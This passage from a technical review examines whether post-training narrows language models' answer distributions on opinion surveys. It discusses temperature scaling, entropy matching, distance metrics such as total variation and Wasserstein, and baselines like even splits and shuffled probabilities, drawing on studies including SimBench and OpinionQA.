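Token-level temperature moves "No" from the second most likely reply to the most likely. Sequence-level temperature keeps the replies in the same order but raises the total for "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.63, because two wordings share that opinion. Neither method rescales the totals for each opinion directly. To do that, a researcher would have to group the replies by opinion first and then apply the temperature to the totals.

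Nobody can simply change the sequence-level temperature, either, because calculating Z requires a sum over every possible reply. Slocum and colleagues build it into training instead. In their modified objective, described earlier, the ratio of the variety weight w to the KL weight β acts as a temperature on the ordinary preference-trained model. At a ratio of 2, the model's stories were about as varied as those sampled at an ordinary temperature of 1.4, with much less damage to the text. Because the method keeps whole replies in the same order of likelihood, it preserves any change that preference training made to the most likely reply.

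### When the model reasons first

If a model reasons before it answers, changing the temperature at the final token has very little effect because the reasoning has already largely determined the answer. Suppose the reasoning favours B in 95 per cent of attempts and A in the rest, and the final letter matches the reasoning with a probability of 0.9999. A temperature of 2 on the final letter lowers that probability to 0.99 and the overall share of B from 0.95 to about 0.94.

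Applying the temperature to the reasoning as well can change how often the model reaches each conclusion. But no simple formula relates the temperature to those frequencies, and some of the new answers may come from errors in the reasoning.

Switching the reasoning off is another option, but it increased variety in only some of the models tested. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and used a program to check each reply and identify its solution. Without reasoning, the chance that two correct replies to the same problem gave different solutions rose from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.293 to 0.426 for Kimi K3. It fell from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8. Reasoning may therefore determine the answer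 early in some models, but it does not explain the lack of variety in all of them.

### What happened when researchers raised the temperature

The most direct evidence on opinions comes from the survey comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the post-trained models matched the American public less well than an even split did. The researchers conclude that raising the temperature does not resolve the collapse. But they report only this setting for the post-trained models, so their results do not show how much the extra randomness helped or whether a higher temperature would have helped more.

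Arabi and colleagues tried more temperatures on their small Qwen model, using prompts that describe a distribution and ask for one draw from it. Temperatures of 1.3 and 1.5 removed at most 9.5 per cent of the error beyond chance variation. On a separate set of 100 distributions, the best single temperature, 2.76, removed 13 per cent, and choosing the best temperature for each distribution removed 19 per cent. Their training method removed 36 per cent on the same set. Adjusting the temperature helped even less on opinion prompts that stated a country's real percentages. The best of four settings reduced the median error only from 0.26 to 0.25, while training reduced it to 0.03.

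One reason for these small gains is that the model's answers were sometimes too spread out already, an error that a higher temperature makes worse. On some of the hardest distributions, their standard deviation was 7 to 15 times what it should have been. The model is also small, and its probabilities were often in the wrong order. A larger model whose probabilities were in the right order but too concentrated might gain more.

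Raising the temperature added variety most clearly in GPT-5.6 Sol. d'Aliberti and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning and collected eight replies to each of 480 problems at five temperatures, three of which appear here.

| Temperature | Correct replies | Problems solved at least once | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 75.2% | 0.96 |
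| 2 | 55.9% | 79.4% | 1.15 |

Part of the rise in the last column comes from the model solving more problems. Dividing that column by the share of problems solved gives 1.03 solutions per solved problem at a temperature of 0 and 1.44 at 2, so the model also found more alternatives, though its accuracy fell by about six points.

Other models responded differently. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 for Grok 4.3, the number of different solutions rose by only 0.05, which could be chance. For Kimi K3, the number of different solutions halved, and accuracy fell from 97 to 21 per cent as most replies ran to the length limit.

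A small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on the problems stayed collapsed at every temperature up to 2. The chance that two of its correct answers differed never exceeded 0.021 on any type of problem with enough correct answers to measure. For a version that kept training on each solution it had found, that chance was 0.562 on graph colouring at a temperature of 1.

These experiments are an easier test of temperature adjustment than a simulated opinion survey would be. They count any additional correct solution as a success, however rare, whereas a simulated survey must also produce each answer in the right proportion.

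### Choosing a matching temperature

A researcher who wants to compare a base model with its post-trained version at equal spread can choose the temperature in three obvious ways, which rest on different assumptions.

| How to choose the temperature | Main assumption | Uses the survey results? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the base model's entropy | Post-training changed the spread and nothing else | No |
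| Fit to human answers | A good fit reflects the model and not the fitting | Yes |
| Fit on factual questions, then apply to opinions | Post-training sharpened facts and opinions equally | No |

Matching entropy requires no human data, but a match on a single question proves nothing, because whenever one option is more probable than every other, there is a temperature that produces any given entropy between zero and the maximum. In the poll, all three models could be matched this way.

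Using one temperature for many questions is more informative than fitting one to each question. If post-training sharpened all the answer distributions equally, the same temperature would return each to its entropy in the base model. Questions whose answers remain much narrower than in the base model are good places to look for a value shift, although post-training may have sharpened those distributions more strongly.

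Fitting the temperature to human answers means using the same survey to adjust the model and to score it. In the made-up poll, a temperature of 5 gives the sharpened model's four answers probabilities of 0.56, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.08. Only 3 per cent of the probability would have to move to match the public, compared with 15 per cent for the base model at its normal setting. The post-trained model then seems to represent the public better than its base model does, but it is only a sharpened copy, and the base model would give exactly the same probabilities at a temperature of 0.5.

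The leak is worse if each question has its own temperature. On a question with two options, some temperature will make the model match the public's split exactly whenever the model gives the more popular option the higher probability. The model would then get a perfect score even if its original probabilities carried no information about the size of the majority. If it gives the less popular option the higher probability, the best temperature is infinite, which replaces its answers with an even split.

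Researchers can reduce the leak by fitting the temperature on some survey questions and scoring the model on others. They should fit the base model's temperature the same way, so that both models have one fitted parameter. The fitted temperature will still carry some information about how divided the public usually is, but it won't be tuned to the questions used for scoring.

Fitting the temperature on factual questions avoids the survey, but it measures a different change. Suppose a base model gives its answers to two-option questions a probability of 0.60 and gets 60 per cent right, while the post-trained model gives them 0.95 and gets 80 per cent right. A temperature of 7.3 would restore the base model's confidence, but 2.1 is enough to restore calibration, because some of the extra confidence is matched by higher accuracy.

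It is also uncertain whether either figure would apply to opinions. A temperature of 2.5, which worked for the tuned model in 2022, would only lower the sharpened poll model's probability for "strongly support" from 0.99 to 0.81. In a real model, the remaining gap between 0.81 and 0.40 could come from stronger sharpening on opinions or from a shift, and results on factual questions would not distinguish between the two.

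Calibration methods are known to have difficulty transferring even from one set of factual questions to another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests them on four preference-trained models, using both questions like those used for fitting, which it describes as the best case, and questions from other domains. Opinion questions differ even more from the fitting data because they have no correct answers to check the result against.

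### Sharpening the base model instead

Instead of raising the post-trained model's temperature, a researcher can lower the base model's until its answers are equally narrow. Temperatures below 1 make unlikely tokens rarer and so avoid the nonsense that high temperatures produce. Low temperatures are not always harmless, though. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* reports that only 8.5 per cent of answers from the post-trained Llama-3.2-1B were valid at a temperature of 0.5.

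Sharpening the base model separates the accuracy lost with a narrower spread from the accuracy lost by favouring a different answer. In the made-up poll, 15 per cent of the base model's probability would have to move to match the public. After sharpening to 0.99 on "strongly support", 44 per cent would have to move. For the post-trained model, which favours "somewhat oppose", the figure is 84 per cent. Of the 69-point increase, 29 points therefore come with the narrower spread and 40 come from concentrating on a different answer. The adjustment uses no human data, because the survey serves only to score the models.

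But this comparison has the same limitation as the others. The base model already favoured "strongly support", so a model that shifted towards that answer would be almost indistinguishable from the sharpened base model.

*Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) tested whether training Qwen3-0.6B to solve mathematics problems improved it only through sharpening. The starting model was already post-trained, so the study isolates the effect of one later stage. Training raised accuracy by 32.5 percentage points, from 43 per cent. The researchers then raised the trained model's temperature until its average entropy per token was at least as high as before training, and 32.2 points of the gain remained.

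As a second check, they used greedy decoding, which no change of temperature can affect, and accuracy still rose by 22 points.

The third check covered 121 problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong but the correct answer appeared at least once in 32 attempts. Sharpening the starting model's answers would have made the wrong answer more common. Training instead reduced its share from 0.28 to 0.11 and raised accuracy by 50 points. This is the mathematical equivalent of a change in the most common answer to an opinion survey, and it is strong evidence that training did more than sharpen this model.

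*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solved different problems at different temperatures, and that base models sampled at many temperatures, without further training, performed about as well as versions trained with reinforcement learning. But this method generates many solutions and selects the best, and an opinion question has no best answer to select.

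Lin and colleagues also found a weakness in entropy matching. They trained another copy of the model to repeat whichever answer it had originally given most often, right or wrong. After 100 training steps, its average entropy per token had fallen by only 0.015 nats, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts was 4.9 points below the starting model's. On problems the starting model had never solved in its first 32 attempts, the share of the most common wrong answer rose from 0.22 to 0.36.

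The per-token average did not show this because only a few tokens in a long reply determine the answer. If one token in a 1,000-token reply determines the opinion, and its entropy falls from 1.32 to 0.06 nats, the average falls by only about 0.001 nats per token. A temperature that restored that average would leave the opinion almost as narrow as before. For free-text opinions, researchers should first group the replies by the answer they give, then match the entropy of those answers.

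## Whether distribution-matching metrics compare the two kinds of model fairly

Most studies of narrowing measure how far each model's answers are from a human survey without adjusting either model's temperature, and they usually find the base model closer. A model can get closer just by spreading its answers out, because people's answers tend to be spread out too. The base model's closer match therefore does not by itself show that it predicts people's opinions better.

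### Three measures of distance

Let P be the people's distribution and Q the model's. The share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite even when a model gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose, whereas the KL divergence from people to model becomes infinite. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask researchers to report whether they took the square root and which logarithm they used, because both choices change the reported value.

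The Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, also counts how many steps along the scale the probability has to move. Santurkar and colleagues chose it for OpinionQA because survey options usually have an order. If every respondent answered "a great deal", total variation would be the same for a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all".

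The table lists scores for several distributions, each compared with people's answers in the made-up poll. The reversed base model has the base model's probabilities in the opposite order, so it gives a probability of 0.40 to "strongly oppose", the least popular answer.

| Distribution | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Even split | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
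| Reversed base model | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| Post-trained, 0.99 on "strongly support" | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Post-trained, 0.99 on "somewhat oppose" | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.39 |

An even split contains no information about public opinion, but on all three measures it scores better than the post-trained model that has the right leading answer. The reversed base model, which has public opinion backwards, also scores better than that post-trained model on two of the measures, and worse only on the Wasserstein distance.

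An even split would simulate this poll's results more closely than a model that nearly always answers "strongly support". But a smaller distance is not a sign of greater knowledge.

A short calculation shows how often this problem should arise. If a share p of people choose the most popular of k answers, a model that always gives that answer has a total variation distance of 1 − p. If no other answer has more than an even share, the distance for an even split is p − 1/k. The model therefore wins only when

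p > (1 + 1/k) / 2

A model that always gives the public's most popular answer scores better than one that picks uniformly at random only if that answer has more than 62.5 per cent support on a four-option question, or more than 75 per cent on a two-option question. When opinion is more divided than that, the random model scores better, even though its answers contain no information about what the public thinks.

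Meister and colleagues tested both baselines. The even split scored 0.363, where lower is better, and putting all the probability on each group's actual top answer scored 0.712. The second figure seems too high, since it would mean that only 29 per cent of people on average chose the top answer. But the even split would still have scored better unless that average was above about 64 per cent.

### Good scores from flat answers

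OpinionQA contains a likely example. The smallest base model in the study, ada, was closer than any other model to all five ideological groups and all five income groups. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models which group to answer as, most moved somewhat closer to that group, but ada was an exception. If its high scores came from knowledge of these groups, it should have been able to use the extra information. Flat answers would explain both results, although a model this small may not follow such prompts.

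Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this explanation more directly. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on matters such as sex, health insurance and income. The spread of people's answers varies greatly between questions. People divide almost evenly on sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The spread of a base model's answers hardly changed between questions but differed much more between models.

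Much of that difference came from a preference for particular letters, especially A. To remove this preference, the researchers asked each question with the options in many orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.80 whatever it stands for. It gives "male" 0.80 when that option comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so the average is 0.50. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on every question, regardless of model size.

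The spread of post-trained models' adjusted answers varied more from question to question, but the answers were not consistently closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance only among the largest models, those above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The adjusted answers of post-trained models were generally more spread out than people's, but this need not contradict the evidence of narrowing. A model that puts 0.99 on the letter A in every order of the options gives a very narrow distribution each time, yet averaging over the orders produces an even split between the options. The average shows how much the answers depend on the content of the options, but not how narrow each distribution was.

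Flat answers also distort comparisons between groups of people. If a model always splits its answers evenly, its distance from any group is that group's own distance from an even split. For example, if one group divides 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 over four options and another divides 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the model has a total variation distance of 0.10 from the first and 0.45 from the second. It appears to represent the first group much better, although its answers contain no information about either group.

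Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic, and that all models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In those polls, the groups closest to the base models gave the most even answers within their categories of ideology, income and religion, while widowed people and the over-65s gave the least even answers for marital status and age. The base models' closeness to certain groups may therefore reflect how evenly those groups answer more than any leaning in the models. Before the adjustment, three large post-trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models, did not follow the pattern.

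Base models could still know something about opinion despite the census results. A question such as "What is your sex?" gives a model almost no basis for an answer when the prompt describes no respondent, while a question about gun laws at least concerns a subject people argue about. A model's preference for certain answer letters also cannot affect free-text replies. But when Grief-Albert and colleagues collected free-text opinions from base models, the models did not clearly outperform an even split either.

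### Shuffling the answers

Randomly reassigning a model's probabilities among the answer options is a direct way to separate spread from knowledge. The shuffle preserves the distribution's entropy but removes any knowledge of which answers are popular. Sorensen and colleagues ran this control in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, alongside one of the few comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions on several surveys.

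They used a 120-item personality questionnaire and 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that both Americans and Japanese people had answered. Each prompt began with worked examples so that the base models would reply with an option letter. They chose the answers in those examples at random, repeated this five times, and averaged the letter probabilities. The table gives the GlobalOpinionQA entropies in nats and the average Jensen–Shannon distances from Americans' answers. The base model's figure is before each arrow and the post-trained model's is after it.

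| Model | Entropy | Distance | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 and Alpaca | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Llama 1 and Tülu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma, 7B | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 family | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

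The last row is the least reliable because the researchers could not confirm that OpenAI built GPT-3.5 Turbo, the post-trained model, on the base model they tested.

The entropy of Americans' answers averaged 0.99 nats. All the base models had higher entropy, and all the post-trained models except Alpaca had lower entropy. Post-training brought Gemma's entropy closer to the human figure, from 0.41 nats above it to 0.18 below, but the distance between its answer distribution and Americans' rose from 0.36 to 0.52. An overly narrow distribution scores much worse than an overly flat one when it concentrates on an unpopular answer, because the flat one still overlaps with every answer that people give.

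The base models kept their full lead after shuffling in all six pairs, based on the differences between the published averages. The Llama 2 base model with 13 billion parameters was 0.16 closer to Americans than its post-trained version, both before and after shuffling. The Gemma base model's lead was also 0.16 both times, and the lead in the other four pairs was 0.02 to 0.07 larger after shuffling. Because shuffling removes the models' information about public opinion, this suggests that the base models' lead comes from their spread.

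Results for Japan and Germany were similar, and no lead shrank by more than 0.02. Results on the personality questionnaire were less consistent. The smaller Llama 2 base model's lead over its post-trained version fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after shuffling, so it did seem to have matched people's answers better on those questions. In the GPT-3 family, the post-trained model was closer to people even before shuffling, at 0.44 against the base model's 0.60.

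These subtractions are only a rough guide, because an average distance doesn't divide neatly into a part due to spread and a part due to knowledge. In the made-up poll, the base model and its sharpened version rank the options identically, yet the base model's lead in total variation grows from 0.29 to 0.43 when averaged over all 24 ways of arranging each model's probabilities. A lead can therefore grow after shuffling even if post-training removed no knowledge, and it could stay the same even if some knowledge was lost. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that entropy accounts for some of the similarity between models and people, that something else may contribute, and that the question needed more work.

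### SimBench and the choice of method

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built the even split into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

U is the even split, so a perfect match scores 100, an even split scores zero, and anything worse than an even split scores below zero. In the made-up poll, the base model would score 50 and the post-trained model about −47. In practice, the researchers divided by the average of TV(P, U) over a dataset, because TV(P, U) is zero on any question where people split evenly.

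The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices. Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions grouped by how much people disagreed, measured as entropy divided by its maximum (0 to 1). Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, reached zero near 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between the gain and human disagreement was −0.942. The made-up poll, at 0.84, would fall just inside the range where tuning lowers the score.

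Some of this pattern would appear even if the base models gave every option equal probability, because flat answers automatically score better on divisive questions. With four options, the total variation distance between an even split and people's answers falls from 0.75 when everyone agrees to zero when people divide evenly. The base models' distance fell by only about 0.25 over the full range of disagreement, after allowing for differences between datasets, so they were not just splitting evenly. The correlation of −0.942 also appears to describe averages over groups of questions, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is for individual questions. A regression on single questions that also accounted for model and dataset explained 17 per cent of the variation in distance.

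In a further analysis, Hu and colleagues divided the effect of tuning into two parts. They estimated that tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1, and that each unit of entropy added 15.6 points. The drop in entropy therefore led to a loss of 1.74 points (calculated from unrounded figures). The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following, so the overall gain was 4.72 points.

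But Hu and colleagues used letter probabilities for the base models and stated distributions for the tuned ones, because tuned models scored much worse on letter probabilities, often far below zero. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* had found the same advantage for stated distributions, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted them because of that result. Using each model's best method makes sense for someone choosing a model to simulate a survey.

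Using a different method for each kind of model makes much less sense for measuring what post-training did. The base model's score reflects which letter it would pick, while the tuned model's score reflects how well it describes a population. A model that nearly always picks one answer can still write out accurate percentages, and it would get full credit for them on SimBench. The gain of 6.46 points may therefore include a benefit from changing the method, which following instructions in ordinary answers would not produce.

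The loss of 1.74 points is probably an underestimate for the same reason. It depends on how much entropy fell from the base model's answer letters to the tuned model's stated percentages, and that drop was modest. When Sorensen and colleagues read letters from both kinds of model, post-training cut the entropy of the Llama 2 models by about half or more. Narrowing therefore probably lowers scores by more than the SimBench figure when someone samples answers one at a time from a tuned model.

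Grief-Albert and colleagues used the same methods on both kinds of model. They found that post-training barely changed the accuracy of stated distributions but clearly worsened sampled answers. Post-training may well have improved some models' descriptions of the public, as SimBench implies, while making the models' own answers match the public less closely.

SimBench contains a few comparisons that avoid the problem. One involves Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. SimBench lists Centaur with the base models, and it scored 8.54, against 1.21 for the original. Further training on human choices can therefore improve the match without a change in how the answer distribution is measured. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored higher still, at 16.56, but that score was based on percentages the model stated.

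The stages of OLMo-2's post-training can also be compared with one another, because all of them used stated distributions. Preference training raised the score from −20.54 to 9.42 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 11.28 to 19.80 in the 32-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from −11.36 to −19.62 in the smallest. It therefore improved the two larger models' descriptions of people, even though this kind of training tends to narrow a model's own answers.

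*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned models on the same held-out tasks. The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons. The paper also proposed a form of post-training meant to preserve the range of possible answers, and models trained this way were the best calibrated of the three kinds in 9 of 15 cases.

### What a fairer comparison would report

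No single number can show both how spread out a model's answers are and whether they are the right ones. In the made-up poll, a few extra columns are enough to distinguish the main cases.

| Distribution | Total variation | Entropy minus people's | Leading answer | "Strongly oppose" (people: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.15 | +0.15 | Right | 0.15 |
| Even split | 0.30 | +0.22 | None | 0.25 |
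| Reversed base model | 0.40 | +0.15 | Wrong | 0.40 |
| Post-trained model | 0.44 | −1.10 or lower | Right | Under 0.01 |

Any reported distance should come with two baselines. One is the distance for an even split across the answers to the same questions. The other is the distance for the model's own probabilities after shuffling them among the answers, averaged over many shuffles. If a base model barely beats the even split, its lead over a post-trained model is not evidence of knowledge. The difference between a model's real and shuffled scores roughly shows how much it gains from putting its probability on the right answers, though this difference also grows as a distribution narrows.

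When a survey has data on individual respondents, a simple statistical model is a harder baseline to beat. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six traits, such as age, education and party. They gave the same traits to an ordered logit model, a standard regression for answers on a scale, and tested it on respondents not used to fit it. On whether vaccines are safe, its predictions had a Wasserstein distance of 0.16 from people's answers, while the language models' distances ranged from 0.38 to 0.67.

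Another measure is how often the model's most common answer matches the public's. It ignores spread, so narrowing alone cannot lower it. It would distinguish the post-trained model that favours "strongly support" from the one that favours "somewhat oppose". It is least reliable where the public is almost evenly split, because sampling error in the survey may determine which answer leads. Researchers could leave out those questions or report them separately.

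Less popular answers need their own check, because a model can miss one entirely and still have a small overall distance. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across three answers, and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. This happened in Huang and Lee's study, where 26 per cent of people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5 per cent.

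The same study shows why matching the amount of spread in people's answers is not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions on vaccine safety had 1.64 times the variance of people's answers, but the model predicted that 34 per cent would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 per cent did. A model can also come close to people's average answer without matching how their answers are distributed. Gemini 3 Flash's average prediction was only 0.05 points from people's on a five-point scale, although it put 63 per cent of its predictions in one category.

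A close match to the whole public can also hide errors about the groups within it. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and a model swaps the two figures. Its overall prediction of 50 per cent is correct, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A report should therefore give the distance for each group and check whether the model reproduces the differences between groups. It should also give sample sizes, because survey results for small groups are uncertain.

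No one method suits both kinds of model, so the safest design is to use several methods on each and publish all the results, letting readers see whether a conclusion depends on the method. The effect can be large. In the scores published by Meister and colleagues, adjusting the temperature of GPT-4's letter probabilities roughly halved its distance, from 0.550 to 0.273.

Agreement with individual respondents cannot replace any of these measures. Huang and Lee had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict whether individual respondents trusted federal oversight of vaccine safety. Formal, survey-style prompts brought its predictions into closer agreement with individuals' answers, by a common statistical measure, but made the overall distribution of its predictions match the respondents' distribution less closely.

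### If matching the public is the wrong goal

Matching the public's distribution of answers matters when a researcher asks a model to stand in for survey respondents. For ordinary advice, a developer has a strong objection to these metrics, because nobody asked the assistant to answer like a random member of the public (see the discussion of calibration). The researchers who built the metrics largely accept this objection. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark to optimise, since a model could raise its score with some groups by reproducing racist views. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

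If developers did optimise for the score, they could improve it while making the model worse. Suppose the post-trained model in the poll picked an option at random 60 per cent of the time. Its probability of "strongly support" would fall to about 0.55, and each of the other answers would rise to about 0.15. Its total variation distance from the public would drop from 0.44 to about 0.05, below the base model's 0.15. But the model would have learned nothing about public opinion, and its advice would be worse.

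If closeness to the public is not a virtue in an assistant, as this objection holds, then a base model's better score is also no reason to prefer its answers to the post-trained model's.

Distance from the public is also a poor measure of what post-training changed, because it doesn't compare the post-trained model with the base model. In the poll, the total variation distance from the public is 0.44 whether post-training sharpened the base model's answers or shifted them, so only a comparison with the base model's probabilities could distinguish the two.
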